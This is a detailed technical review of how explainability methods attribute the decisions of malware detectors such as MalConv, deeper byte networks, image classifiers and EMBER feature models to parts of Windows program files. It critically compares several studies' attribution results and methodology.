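They also trained a slower network that reads the 328 bytes in order and gives each position an attention weight, which sets how much that position contributes to the classification. Its 70 most heavily weighted bytes overlapped with nine of the ten fields that mattered most to the trees, including the bit that marks a file as a DLL and the sizes of the certificate, debug and import tables. The only DOS header bytes among the 70 were the first and last, and the trees also gave DOS fields almost no importance. Attention weights are rough evidence because the network carries information forward as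 it reads, so a large weight at one byte can reflect something it read earlier. Still, both models gave the most weight to the part of the header that describes the program.

### Where MalConv's filters respond

Raff and colleagues then built MalConv and used class activation maps to find which 500-byte stretches of a file produced the highest outputs from the model's filters. They did this for 224 random files from the public test set and identified the part of the file containing each stretch.

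| Part of the file | Stretches pushing towards malicious | Stretches pushing towards benign |
|---|---|---|
| PE header | 15,871 (61%) | 11,183 (58%) |
| Code (.text and CODE) | 3,493 (13%) | 2,919 (15%) |
| Data (.data and .rdata) | 1,052 (4%) | 666 (3%) |
| UPX1 | 697 (3%) | 596 (3%) |
| Everything else, including resources | 5,119 (20%) | 3,926 (20%) |
| Total | 26,232 | 19,290 |

A typical header is about a thousand bytes long, so it touches three of the roughly 2,000 stretches in a 1 MB file. About 60% of the responses therefore came from a very small part of the file. The header's share is nearly the same in both columns, so the network did not treat the header mainly as evidence of either malware or harmlessness.

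Raff and colleagues found the figures encouraging. Their earlier models, which relied on exact short byte sequences, had got almost all their information from the header in the same kind of file. About 40% of MalConv's responses came from outside the header, including from code.

The table, though, gives every stretch equal weight, whether it barely moved the score or determined the classification. The two totals also add up to 45,522, but 128 filters and 224 files can produce at most 28,672 winning stretches, so many stretches must be counted in both columns or several times in one.

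One of the team's failed designs indirectly supports the idea that most of a file is of little use to a network like this. They trained networks on separate chunks of 500 to 10,000 bytes, giving each chunk its file's label. These networks reached accuracies of up to 95%, but often only 65–80% on new files. Raff and colleagues concluded that most chunks contain code or data that any program might have, so the networks could only memorise them. Few chunks of that size would have included a header.

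### Integrated gradients and the DOS header

Two years later, Demetrio and colleagues reached a much harsher conclusion about the same design. They applied integrated gradients, with the empty file as the baseline, to a MalConv with a 1 MB window that Anderson and Roth's team had trained and released with EMBER. In the one malware file their figures show, the COFF and optional headers received more attribution than any section, although the code section also received a large share. Within the DOS header, some bytes pushed the score towards malicious and others towards benign.

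They concluded that MalConv had learned nothing meaningful from the code and data sections and was separating the classes by spurious features of the header. Their own figure doesn't fully support this, because the code section matters a good deal in it. A single file is also weak evidence, and Perasso and colleagues later measured the weight on DOS headers and slack bytes over 420 files.

The credit for the DOS header was the most striking part of the result. Windows uses only two of the header's fields, and Demetrio and colleagues point out that the remaining bytes are the same in practically every program, so they expected these bytes to get no credit.

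If the DOS header bytes really are the same in every program, no network can use them to tell programs apart, however much credit they receive. The credit may come partly from the baseline, because integrated gradients compares the file with an empty one, which has no DOS header. MalConv's wide filters could add to the effect. The first 500 bytes of a file usually contain the DOS header, the DOS stub, the COFF header and much of the optional header, and a filter adds up a contribution from each of those bytes. If a filter responds because of the checksum, for example, the constant bytes around it can receive credit too.

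Demetrio and colleagues also had causal evidence. Changing bytes in the DOS header altered MalConv's verdict on 52 of 60 malware files, so the score depends on those bytes when they take unusual values. This is a weakness in a detector, since Windows ignores those values. But the result doesn't show that the bytes contributed much to the original verdicts, when they had the same values as in any other program.

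### Deeper networks trained on millions of files

Coull and Gardner, at the security company FireEye, had far more data. They trained three copies of the five-layer network that reads the first 100 KB of a file and tested them on 16.55 million files from the summer of 2018, all newer than the training files.

| Network | Training files | Share of malware in training | AUC | Byte values set apart |
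|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.27 million | 50% | 0.98 | 13 |
| Baseline | 15.62 million | 20% | 0.96 | 31 |
| Baseline with dropout | 15.62 million | 20% | 0.87 | 158 |

They examined each network at three levels, starting with the embeddings. The last column of the table counts the byte values whose embeddings are far from all the others, which suggests that classification depends on distinguishing them. In both the small and the baseline networks, these included the letters e, o and t and the byte 0xE8, which is the function-call instruction in program code. The embeddings therefore already separated bytes associated with text and control flow, before the networks combined any bytes into patterns.

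For the next level, they recorded the 100 strongest responses of the first layer's filters in each of 4,000 files. They also disassembled six ransomware samples from the NotPetya, WannaCry and BadRabbit outbreaks to see what the filters were responding to. Some filters responded to fragments of function names, such as those of Windows encryption functions, and others to short runs of instructions, such as those that prepare arguments for a function call. Dropout made the filters more selective. One filter in the dropout network responded only to the word "Directory", and the network's most active filter responded only to runs of the byte 0xFF between sections.

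In malware, the small network's strongest responses were concentrated in the headers, while the dropout network's were spread across several areas of the file. The other networks had also responded to most of those areas. In benign files, the three networks responded in much the same places.

A strong response in the first layer may not affect the verdict, because four more layers follow. Coull and Gardner therefore applied GradientSHAP to the same six ransomware files, using the 4,000-file background. The instruction patterns were no longer among the important features, and the features that remained resembled a list a malware analyst might have written.

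For the WannaCry worm, the strongest signs of malware included a checksum of zero and a missing security directory, the optional header's entry for a signature certificate. Coull and Gardner's talk slides also label the time stamp, the names of the .text and .rdata sections, and a .data section more than ten times larger in memory than on disk. Evidence from outside the header included the names of imported functions for opening web addresses and creating Windows services. The networks also gave weight to the import and export tables of a second program embedded in the worm.

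In several of the ransomware files, the Rich header was the strongest evidence for the benign class. Its scrambled contents look random, so the network shouldn't be able to learn anything from them. Coull and Gardner think the network detects the fixed text beside the Rich header and so learns only that the header is present, which would be enough to show that the file was built with Microsoft's linker. They did not test this hypothesis, for example by removing the header and scoring the files again.

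Without dropout, a zero in the checksum field was evidence of malware, whereas with dropout a non-zero value was evidence for the benign class. Zero is the more suspicious value in both cases, but dropout changed which files get a large attribution from the field. Coull and Gardner connect this with a wider pattern, in which dropout replaced features specific to malware with features that apply equally to both classes.

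They suggest that the same pattern explains the falling AUC. More data and dropout normally help a network on new files, but here the network trained on the fewest and oldest files did best. Perhaps detection works best with features specific to malware, like those used in traditional antivirus signatures. They also consider whether the dropout network needed more training, but its validation error had already levelled off.

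The comparison can't isolate the effect of data volume, because the training sets for the small and baseline networks also differ in the period the files came from, the proportion of malware and how the team sampled malware families. The effect of dropout is clearer, since the baseline and dropout networks used the same data and design, but that result comes from only one trained network of each kind.

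### Why the studies disagree

Coull and Gardner write that their results are in "stark contrast" to those of Demetrio and colleagues, and suggest that depth and training data explain the difference. In their slides, they describe only a partial contradiction.

The paper overstates the contradiction, because most of the features that Coull and Gardner name are in the header. The checksum and the security directory belong to the optional header, the section names and sizes come from the section table, and the Rich header comes just before the COFF header. Demetrio and colleagues found that the COFF and optional headers had the most weight in MalConv, roughly as expected if the network used the checksum and the security directory. They totalled the weights by region, so their results cannot show whether it did. Coull and Gardner looked up individual fields and could give each a plausible meaning,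 so some of the difference between "spurious" and "meaningful" may come from how closely each team looked.

Some real differences remain, and Coull and Gardner stress network depth most as the explanation. A deep network can combine small patterns into larger ones, whereas MalConv has a single layer of filters and discards the positions where they match. But none of these studies applied the same attribution method to a shallow and a deep network trained on the same files, and Coull and Gardner leave the effect of architecture to future work.

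A recent result is evidence against network depth as the main cause of reliance on the header. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a MalConv on part of a collection of 184,103 Windows files. It had the same shallow design as its predecessors, but 86% of the attribution fell in the body of the file and 0.8% in the DOS header. Changing the DOS header altered the verdict on one of 1,000 malware files, compared with 52 of 60 in 2019. So the weakness that Demetrio and colleagues found is not inherent in MalConv's design.

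Depth doesn't consistently improve accuracy either. Raff and colleagues tried up to 13 layers, and accuracy only fell. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory* (2020), which describes a successor called MalConv2, reports that one layer of very wide filters had beaten deep stacks of narrow ones on inputs of two million bytes. A deep network has to compress inputs of that size severely to fit them into memory. In *Bytes to Threats* (2026), Eljamal and Hendawi used only the first 50,000 bytes as input, and the deeper network did better. AvastNet, which is convolutional, reached 97.98% accuracy, compared with 95.71% for MalConv.

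The evidence that training matters is stronger. Coull and Gardner's baseline and dropout networks had the same design and used the same files, and dropout alone spread the strongest first-layer responses in malware beyond the header. The three MalConv studies each used a different collection, one from an antivirus company, one from EMBER, and one from Canale's mixture of public malware and open-source software. Differences between those collections could easily change which part of a file is simplest to use for separating the classes.

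MalConv's 500-byte windows may also favour the header, though none of the studies tested this explanation. Its filters move forward 500 bytes at a time, and each filter has separate weights for each of its 500 positions. A pattern lines up with the same weights in two programs only if it starts at the same position within a window. The DOS header always does, because it starts at byte 0, and the COFF header usually starts within a few hundred bytes of it. A function in the code section can start anywhere, and a shift of ten bytes lines it up with different weights. Header patterns should therefore be easier for MalConv to learn. Coull and Gardner's first layer moves one byte at a time, so it doesn't have this problem. Canale's result shows that either any such preference can be overcome or the attribution method hid it.

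The attribution methods themselves differ in nearly every respect:

| Study | What receives credit | Starting point | How the credits are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff and colleagues | a 500-byte stretch | none | count of stretches in each region |
| Demetrio and colleagues | a single byte | an empty file | signed sum over each region |
| Coull and Gardner | a single byte | 4,000 malicious and benign files | sum over neighbouring bytes with the same sign |
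| Canale | a single byte | none | share of the total in each region |

Signed credits can cancel out over a large code section. Counting stretches avoids this but ignores the size of each effect. Canale multiplied the plain gradient by the input, and that gradient can be close to zero for the features that led to a confident prediction. His MalConv made confident predictions on almost everything, so its 86% might be different under integrated gradients. The field-by-field results also come from very few files. The figures of Demetrio and colleagues cover one, and Coull and Gardner used six, all of them ransomware. Raff and colleagues mapped 224, but at a resolution too coarse to separate the DOS header from the fields that follow it.

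On this evidence, training data and attribution method explain the disagreement at least as well as depth. Separating the three factors would require running all the methods on one network, and then one method on several networks trained on the same files.

### Using the body instead

Giving weight to the header is a problem only if the rest of the file provides better evidence, and the newer studies suggest that it doesn't always.

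For some collections, the start of the file is nearly all a network needs. Eljamal and Hendawi fine-tuned a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on a public collection of 201,549 Windows files. It reached 98.13% accuracy with the first 50,000 bytes of each file and 98.48% with the first 200,000. They did not compute attributions, and 50,000 bytes is enough for the header and a good deal of code, so it is unclear which of the two the network used.

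Their errors are weak evidence that content matters. Among the files with the most random-looking bytes, the transformer flagged 14.24% of the benign programs as malware, compared with 1.94% of benign programs overall, and missed only 0.08% of the malware. It seems to have associated compression or encryption with malware, which Raff and colleagues had hoped MalConv would avoid. But packed programs also tend to have unusual headers, so this pattern could have come partly from the header.

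Canale found that classification from the first 4 KB of each file worked as well as classification from the whole file, with an AUC above 0.9999 in both cases. Yet attribution had placed most of the weight in the body. These findings are consistent if the header and the body each contain enough information to separate the classes. A network can then rely on either, and a high attribution for one part doesn't mean that the detector would fail without it. The classes in this collection were easy to separate. Even a count of byte values reached an AUC of 0.990, and each group of EMBER features reached at least 0.998 by itself.

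In a harder test, Canale kept 3,634 benign programs built with Microsoft's compiler out of the training data, so that all the benign training files came from other build tools. On these programs MalConv's AUC fell from 0.999993 to 0.958. At a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 29.9% of them as malware, compared with 0.09% of benign files from familiar tools. At a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms at 1%, it caught no malware. A version of MalConv2 that read whole files had an AUC of 0.947, so the drop was not caused by MalConv's window cutting off part of the program.

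Canale concludes that the networks had learned to recognise build tools as much as malware. A compiler leaves traces throughout the code and data it produces, so a network can recognise the compiler without giving the header much weight. A tree ensemble trained on EMBER features, which include many parsed header fields, was more reliable than the networks on the same programs, keeping an AUC of 0.9996 and still catching 99.2% of the malware.

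In Coull and Gardner's networks, a trace of Microsoft's linker seemed to count towards a benign verdict. Canale's networks were trained on no benign software built with Microsoft's compiler, and they flagged nearly a third of such software as malware.

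## How much weight falls on padding, slack and other bytes without program logic?

Demetrio and colleagues found attribution on the DOS header of one malware file, but the header studies didn't measure how much of a network's attribution falls on bytes without program logic. Perasso and colleagues tried to measure this for three regions they consider irrelevant to whether a program is malicious: the DOS header, the slack bytes and the overlay.

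### From credits to a single score

They start by running integrated gradients on each file, with the empty file as the baseline and 50 points along the line. They square the credits, add up the squares within each region and divide by the sum of squares for the whole file. This gives each region a share between 0 and 1. The average share of a region $R$ over a set of files $X$ is

$$r_R = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \frac{\lVert \text{IG}_R(x) \rVert_2^2}{\lVert \text{IG}(x) \rVert_2^2}$$

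where $\text{IG}_R(x)$ holds the credits of the bytes in that region. The network's score is the code share minus the other three:

$$r_{\text{code}} - r_{\text{DOS}} - r_{\text{slack}} - r_{\text{overlay}}$$

The score is 1 if all the attribution is on code and −1 if it is all on the three regions that Perasso and colleagues call spurious. A network can score above 0 even if most of its attribution is outside code. For example, a network with 30% of its attribution on code, 10% on slack and 60% on icons and other resources would score 0.2. A positive score therefore doesn't justify Perasso and colleagues' interpretation that the network gives most of its weight to the features that matter.

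They applied the method to two networks that others had already trained on EMBER. One is a MalConv with a 1 MB window, and the other is the deeper network of Coull and Gardner, which reads 100 KB. They used 210 malicious files, 30 from each of seven types such as ransomware, keyloggers and coin miners, and 210 benign files from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation.

The first four columns of numbers below are theirs. The last two follow from them by subtraction, assuming that the regions don't overlap.

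| Network and files | Code | Slack | DOS header | Overlay | Rest of the file | Score for this class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 0.5388 | 0.2567 | 0.0493 | 0 | 0.1552 | 0.2328 |
| MalConv, malware | 0.5111 | 0.0911 | 0.0705 | 0 | 0.3273 | 0.3495 |
| Deeper network, benign | 0.4802 | 0.4082 | 0.0228 | 0 | 0.0888 | 0.0492 |
| Deeper network, malware | 0.5529 | 0.1117 | 0.0273 | 0 | 0.3081 | 0.4139 |

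Perasso and colleagues report only one score per network, 0.2939 for MalConv and 0.2502 for the deeper network, and describe the two as largely similar. The classes are the same size, so each score should be the mean of the two class scores. That mean is 0.291 for MalConv, close to the reported figure, but 0.232 for the deeper network, a gap the paper doesn't explain. MalConv scores higher on both the reported figures and the means.

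The single score also hides a difference between the deeper network's results on malware and on benign files. It scores higher than MalConv on malware but close to zero on benign files, where slack gets almost as much attribution as code.

### Why benign files might have more weight on slack

Both networks put a larger share on slack in benign files than in malware, 26% against 9% for MalConv and 41% against 11% for the deeper network. Perasso and colleagues suggest that the networks may focus too much on unused space. The choice of files could also explain much of this difference.

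All the benign files come from a single Windows folder, so the comparison is between Windows components and malware. Raff and colleagues had already found that models can learn "from Microsoft" in place of "benign". The networks here were trained on EMBER's wider mix of software, but the files used to explain them have the same bias toward Microsoft. Benign programs from other companies, built with different tools, might have quite different slack shares.

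Windows components may also contain more slack. The amount depends on the alignment unit the developer chose. A section can end with up to 511 slack bytes if the unit is 512 bytes, and up to 4,095 if it is 4,096. Perasso and colleagues don't report how many slack bytes the files in each class contain, so we can't tell whether each slack byte received more credit or there were just more of them.

The empty-file baseline lets zero-valued bytes receive attribution, so it probably raises the share that falls on slack. But both classes had the same baseline, so it can't explain the difference between them unless they differ in the amount or content of their slack.

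The squared credits also have no sign, so they don't show which way slack pushed the verdicts on the Windows files. It might have pushed them towards benign, as a familiar trace of how Microsoft builds its software, or towards malicious, with other evidence outweighing it. These would be different faults in a detector. Perasso and colleagues plot MalConv's average signed credits by position in the file, and the plot has peaks outside the code section, but they don't give a signed total for slack. They also don't report how many of the 420 files each network classified correctly.

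Slack bytes are easy to overwrite without breaking the program, so one could test whether they matter by replacing them with slack from malware, or with random bytes, and scoring the files again. Perasso and colleagues did not run this test. If the scores hardly moved, a slack share of 41% would be poor evidence of what decides the verdict.

### The missing overlay

The overlay's share is zero in all four rows. Perasso and colleagues say the networks may give overlays no weight, but they also note that many files are longer than the networks' windows. An overlay sits at the end of a file, so truncation removes it first.

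Truncation can explain more of the zeros for the deeper network than for MalConv. The preprint by Perasso and colleagues described most of the files as longer than 1 MB, but the published version reports that 283 of the 420 files are longer than 100 KB and 100 are longer than 1 MB. The deeper network therefore received only the beginning of two-thirds of the files and would have missed nearly all of their overlays. MalConv received 320 of the files in full, so truncation didn't hide any overlays they had. However, the paper doesn't report how many files had an overlay, and a share of zero is uninformative for a file without one.

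Other experiments show that MalConv's score depends on data appended to a file, although ordinary data rarely influences it enough to reverse a verdict. Canale appended bytes to 1,000 malware files that his MalConv had detected. Up to 100 KB of random bytes changed no verdicts, and bytes from benign programs changed at most 1%. But when he used the network's gradients to choose the bytes, 1 KB got 2.6% of the files past the detector, and 10 KB got 16.8% past it. Real overlays often contain signature certificates, and *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) found byte patterns from certificates among the dominant features of a malware classifier.

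### Can code get half the attribution if the header matters most?

The code section gets between 48% and 55% of the attribution in Perasso and colleagues' table. This seems to conflict with earlier studies. Raff and colleagues found about 60% of MalConv's strongest responses in the header, and Demetrio and colleagues found more attribution on the COFF and optional headers than on any section. Most of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things.

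Perasso and colleagues' score leaves out most of the header. It counts attribution to the DOS header as spurious, but neither adds nor subtracts attribution to the COFF header, the optional header or the section table. That attribution falls in the "rest of the file" column, along with attribution to data, resources and often the import table. For MalConv, this column holds 16% of the attribution on benign files and 33% on malware. The optional header could account for most of this without changing the score.

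If we counted everything outside the code section against the network, the four class scores would be 0.08 and 0.02 for MalConv, and −0.04 and 0.11 for the deeper network. That would be too harsh, because imported functions are good evidence of what a program does. But it shows that the clearly positive scores depend on leaving the rest of the file out of the calculation.

The header is also tiny, so code can dominate the total even when a network responds far more strongly to each byte of the header. If a benign program has a 64-byte DOS header, a 400,000-byte code section and MalConv's average shares, the code has eleven times the DOS header's share but 6,250 times as many bytes. The average squared credit per byte is therefore about 570 times higher in the DOS header, which corresponds to a typical credit about 24 times as large.

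Perasso and colleagues acknowledge that longer sections contribute more to their score. Squaring the credits partly offsets this by giving a few large credits more weight than many small ones. Suppose 10,000 bytes of code have a credit of 0.001 each, and a four-byte header field has 0.5 per byte. Adding the credits gives 10 for the code and 2 for the field, so the code gets 83%. Adding the squares gives 0.01 and 1, so the code's share falls to 1%. With squaring, a code share above one half is therefore stronger evidence that at least some bytes in the code section received large credits.

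Those bytes need not be instructions that reveal malicious behaviour. Canale's networks seemed to recognise compilers, which leave traces throughout a program's code. The code may also be misidentified. Because malware authors often rename or remove the .text section, Perasso and colleagues count the first section marked as executable, which may hold compressed data in a packed file. In a file packed with UPX, it is normally the empty UPX0 section, so the code share would be zero and the compressed program would count as part of the rest of the file. This might explain some of the 31–33% in the rest of the file for malware, though they don't say how many of the files are packed.

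### Padding inside the file and padding added by the model

Slack is padding that the linker writes into a program. A model may also pad a short file to the required length. MalConv uses a separate symbol for this padding, which distinguishes it from slack. Perasso and colleagues' method cannot measure how much weight MalConv gives that symbol, because their baseline consists entirely of it. The slack shares therefore concern bytes in the programs themselves.

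The distinction is easier to miss in models that treat a program as a picture. These models turn each byte into a grey pixel, from black for 0 to white for 255, and arrange the pixels in rows from the start of the file to the end. A network designed for photographs then classifies the picture, usually by malware family. In one dataset used in *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026), each picture shows the first 50,176 bytes of a file, with zeros added if the file is shorter. A black area can therefore be slack, an empty stretch of data or zeros added after the end of the file, and a heatmap that highlights the area doesn't show which.

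Convolutional networks often add a border of zeros around their input so that their filters can cover its edges. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *SeqNet*, argue that this is harmful in pictures of programs, because the border touches both ends of every row and so puts artificial zeros next to bytes from the middle of the file. The border may also give the network information about position in the picture. Their detector, SeqNet, stretches or shrinks each file to a single line of 262,144 values, with border zeros only at the two ends. It reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 96.4% for a very similar network that took pictures as input and 98.0% for MalConv.

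Xu and colleagues then used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based class activation map, and averaged the heatmaps over their validation set of 24,110 files. The average was highest at the beginning and end of the file, especially the beginning. They explain this by saying that the PE header summarises the whole program. That would account for the beginning but not the end, where programs may have resources, relocation data, an overlay or slack. The border zeros could also contribute, since Xu and colleagues say these mark where the program starts and stops.

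Xu and colleagues compared the heatmaps of four randomly chosen files with the positions of malicious code that analysts had found by disassembling the programs. The bright spots were close to the malicious code. But the paper shows only what they call the key part of each heatmap, and they report a lot of noise in the full ones. With many bright spots across a file, some are likely to be near malicious code by chance, and four selected extracts aren't enough to rule this out.

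### What image heatmaps can locate

The heatmaps of image-based models are usually much coarser. In *Through the Static*, Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025) computed seven-by-seven heatmaps for networks that sort malware into families. Each row of cells covers a seventh of the file, or about 150 KB of a 1 MB program, and each cell covers short strips of bytes spread across that range. Slack of a few hundred bytes is far too small to identify on such a map without inspecting the file and guessing.

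For the Elkern family, Brosolo and colleagues found that one highlighted area contained the PE header and another contained the resources, including text showing that the programs were written in Delphi. For Vtflooder, the highlighted area lay between two sections, just before the imports. It might be slack, but the network could equally have responded to the end of one section or the start of the next. Brosolo and colleagues call the pattern unusual and recommend further analysis.

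*The Road Less Traveled* (Brosolo, Vinod P and Conti, 2025) provides a clearer case of a network using empty space. It compares three methods: a class activation map, SHAP, and occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the prediction changes. For the Debris family of worms, all three highlighted the area just after the PE header instead of the header itself. The researchers inspected the files and found an empty stretch there that is peculiar to the family. The stretch contains no program logic, but it is a good way to recognise these worms. The dataset had no benign files, so the study doesn't show whether empty space would help to separate malware in general from benign programs.

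The same study suggests that networks may rely on overlays when files are packed. Packing the test files with UPX reduced the classifier's precision from 93.4% to 39.5%. Adding packed versions of some files to the training data raised it to 63.5%. On packed files, the heatmaps gave less weight to the top of the image and more to the bottom. Brosolo and colleagues explain that UPX rewrites the header and sections but copies the overlay unchanged, so the end of the file is the part that still resembles the training data. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the position of the bright areas and did not remove the overlays to check.

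A bachelor's thesis by de Jonge (2026), *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*, tries to connect heatmaps to file structure more systematically. He trained a network on 10,010 Windows and Linux files in 14 classes, two of them benign, and matched the rows of each heatmap to the sections of the file. He averaged the heat over each section's rows instead of adding it up, so a section doesn't score higher just because it is long.

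For Windows files, Grad-CAM gave the highest average scores to .rdata (0.69), which holds constants; .eh_frame (0.69), which holds error-handling tables; and .data (0.63). The code section, .text, came seventh with 0.39. SHAP and LIME also ranked these three sections highest. Covering the three highest-ranked sections for each family reduced the network's accuracy below 50%, so the network needed at least some of that material. De Jonge suspects that .eh_frame reveals which tool built a program, since only some compilers produce it.

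In Perasso and colleagues' results, by contrast, code had by far the largest share. The tasks and networks differ, but comparing totals with averages could by itself reverse the order, because a long code section can have a large total and a low average. The header region is also absent from de Jonge's ten highest Grad-CAM averages, although SeqNet's heatmaps were brightest there.

Matching by rows is also imprecise. The .bss section reserves memory for variables with no initial value and normally takes up no space in the file. Its average heat under SHAP is still 0.25, about the same as for the import table in .idata. That heat probably belongs to other bytes that de Jonge's method matched to the same rows.

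*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) gives a more favourable reading of such maps. It cites heatmaps from Nazim and colleagues that often highlighted the header, code or resources, and treats this as a reason to trust the classifier. But those regions make up much of a typical program, so a bright area covering a seventh of the file's length would often overlap one of them by chance.

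## What do attributions show about detectors built on engineered features?

Many columns of an engineered feature vector mix several measurements, so an analyst can know which column mattered without knowing what in the file was responsible. This limits how much easier engineered features are to interpret than raw bytes, even though experts define each feature before training. Attributions for raw bytes often leave it unclear what a highlighted area contains.

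### SHAP rankings on EMBER

Elastic's blog post *Opening the machine learning black box with model interpretability* is an early SHAP analysis of EMBER. It came from Endgame, which created EMBER and joined Elastic in 2019. The post explains the benchmark model released with the dataset, which uses the original 2,351 features, and plots SHAP values for all the files. It ranks machine type, the processor a program is built for, as the most important feature. High values of this feature push the score towards malicious, and low values push it towards benign.

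The top feature is one of ten bins into which EMBER hashes the machine type, and Elastic doesn't say which processor a high value stands for. Most Windows programs are built for 32-bit or 64-bit processors, so this bin probably separates the two. That could be a strong signal if most of the malware in the collection is 32-bit, but it doesn't describe what a program does.

The post calls machine type the most important feature because its high and low values correspond closely to high and low SHAP values. This pattern shows that the feature's effect has a consistent direction, but it doesn't show that the effect is large. Studies normally rank features by the average size of their attributions, ignoring the sign. A feature can have large attributions without a consistent direction if its effect depends on other features.

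In *Application of Explainable AI Methods to Improve the Interpretability of Malware Detection*, Edeev (2026) trained a LightGBM model, a type of boosted tree ensemble, on 48,000 files from before January 2024 and tested it on 12,000 later ones, with an accuracy of 97.35%. All 60,000 files came from EMBER-2024, and half were malicious. Virtual size, the memory a program takes up when loaded, had the largest attributions on average, followed by file size and the number of imported functions. Bins from the byte and byte-entropy histograms were also influential.

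Edeev concludes that the model relies on "deep structural anomalies rather than superficial noise". In this interpretation, an unusually large file may contain padding to evade scanners with a size limit, and an unusually small one may be a downloader. The ranking can't confirm this, because it doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect and the interpretation fits large and small files equally well. The paper gives signed credits for only one file, where import count (−0.055), file size (−0.038) and virtual size (−0.006) all pushed towards benign. If these are log-odds, the largest lowers the odds of malware by about 5%, which would rarely be enough to change the classification.

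There are other reasons to be cautious about Edeev's ranking. The paper doesn't state how many files the ranking covers, and its abstract names leading features that differ from those in the ranking, including file entropy and suspicious function calls. It describes 2,381 features, the size of the older EMBER vector, although EMBER-2024 has 2,568. The model has 300 trees with up to 31 leaves each, while the benchmark detector of Joyce and colleagues has 500 trees with 64, so the ranking may not hold for that detector.

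These two studies provide too little evidence to establish what EMBER detectors rely on. In both, the top feature is a general property of the file rather than a particular function or piece of code. This may be partly because EMBER gives file size one column but spreads imports over 1,280, so each import column may receive a low attribution even if imports matter a great deal in total.

### What a single column can mean

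EMBER hashes function names into 1,024 of its import bins and library names into the other 256. If the programs in a collection import 100,000 different functions, each function bin covers about 98 of them, and its global rank may combine the effects of several unrelated functions. The hashing software also gives each name a plus or minus sign, so two functions in the same bin can cancel to zero, as if the program imported neither.

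The problem is less severe when explaining a single file. If a program imports 100 functions, about nine in ten of them have a bin to themselves, so an analyst can hash the program's imports again and usually find the name behind a highlighted bin. However, the trees were trained on all the functions that share that bin, so a harmless function may be highlighted because a malicious one in the training data fell in the same bin. Rehashing also can't recover a name when the highlighted bin's value is zero.

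Features based on section names are also hard to interpret because EMBER assigns each name to one of 50 bins and adds up a measurement, such as entropy, for the sections in that bin. A total entropy of 7.6 could come from one section that is almost certainly compressed or from two ordinary sections with an entropy of 3.8 each.

The histograms involve no hashing, but their bins are also hard to interpret. A byte-histogram bin records one value's share of all the bytes, and that value may occur in code, text and images. The shares also depend on each other. If a developer doubles a program's length by adding zeros, the share of every other byte value halves, even though the original content is unchanged. The byte-entropy histogram combines 16 ranges of byte value with 16 levels of randomness, so compressing a program tends to raise all 16 bins at the highest level. The trees can use any of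 these bins, so the credit for compression may be spread among them.

Hashing keeps the feature vector small but loses readable names. One alternative is to give every distinct value its own column. *Impact of Feature Encoding on Malware Classification Explainability* (2023) reports that this turned 77 features into 85,102, which repeatedly crashed the researchers' computing environment. They kept only the ten most influential original features. Vuran Sarı and Acı (2025), in *A hybrid CNN-GRU model with XAI-Driven interpretability using LIME and SHAP*, also kept the names of imported functions and libraries, so a SHAP value in their study can refer to a named function. But they had only 2,000 different files, which they expanded to 8,000 by copying.

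### Adding up credits by group

Elastic considered a plot of all 2,351 credits too cluttered, so for single files the team added up the credits within each of EMBER's eight feature groups and listed the five strongest features separately. One of these was feature 620, which the post describes as information about exports. The team wanted to find out which export was responsible, but the general file information group records only the number of exported functions, so no attribution method could recover the name.

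The way credits are combined can reverse a ranking of groups of features, as it can for regions of raw bytes. Suppose three header features have credits of +0.40 for machine type, −0.25 for linker version and −0.10 for the time stamp. Eight import bins have +0.05 each, and all other credits are zero.

| How the groups are compared | Header | Imports |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single credit, ignoring sign | 0.40 | 0.05 |
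| Sum of signed credits | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| Sum of credits, ignoring sign | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The three strongest features all belong to the header, but their attributions nearly cancel out. A plot of signed group totals would therefore show imports as the main reason for the verdict. The feature ranking and the group ranking are both correct, but only the signed totals show each group's net effect on the score.

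Adding up the SHAP values of a group's features can also give a different result from treating the group as a single feature. Suppose a detector raises the score by 1 only if a program has two particular imports and a zero checksum. Each of the three features gets a third of the credit, so the imports get two-thirds in total. If the two imports are instead treated as one feature, they get half the credit and the checksum gets the other half. Features also combine in real data. In EMBER-2024, Mohseni and colleagues found that the data directories, headers, signature features and imports carry information together that they lack separately, up to about 0.2 bits for a pair of groups. In EMBER-2018, the byte histogram, byte-entropy and string groups overlap instead, so a group's rank can also depend on how much of its information other groups also carry.

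### Byte n-grams

A byte n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive bytes, and a detector can use its presence or absence in a file as a feature. No expert has to define these features. A simple linear model can give each one a weight, and the weights show directly how the model reaches its score, so SHAP isn't needed.

Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, trained such models on the antivirus company's 400,000 files, the same files later used for MalConv. The files contained almost 36 billion different 6-grams. The researchers kept the 200,000 that occurred in the most files and fitted a logistic regression that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on public malware and on software that came mostly from Microsoft.

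Under the strongest setting, which keeps the fewest features, the model trained on public data selected pieces of the text "Microsoft Corporation". With about ten 6-grams, it reached 91% accuracy in cross-validation. The "from Microsoft" shortcut was visible in the weights but not in the accuracy. A model trained on the public data flagged about 40% of the benign programs from outside Microsoft as malware, even though those programs had been in its training set.

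The model trained on the company's files selected pieces of the strings "KERNEL32.DLL" and function names beginning with "GetProc". A version using 4-grams selected fragments such as `l="r` and `ireA`. These match parts of `level="requireAdministrator"`, which programs use to request administrator rights from Windows. If the fragments came from that phrase, the model had found text that gives some information about what a program is meant to do.

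To interpret the larger models, Raff and colleagues joined overlapping and neighbouring 6-grams into longer sequences. About 17% of these were readable text, such as imported function names and section names. Another 43% were very simple patterns, often long runs of the bytes 0x00 and 0xFF. The remaining 40% were hard to interpret, and disassembling them did not always produce meaningful code.

Raff and colleagues suspected that most of the information that carried over to new files came from the header and from plain text, which can occur anywhere in a program. The MalConv paper later summarized this less cautiously, crediting the header with almost all the information. Some of the original results also suggest that the n-gram model used information other than text. A model that used only whole text strings did not match it when both were trained on the company's files. Up to 74% of the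 chosen 6-grams occurred in areas as random as program code, although packed data can look like this too.

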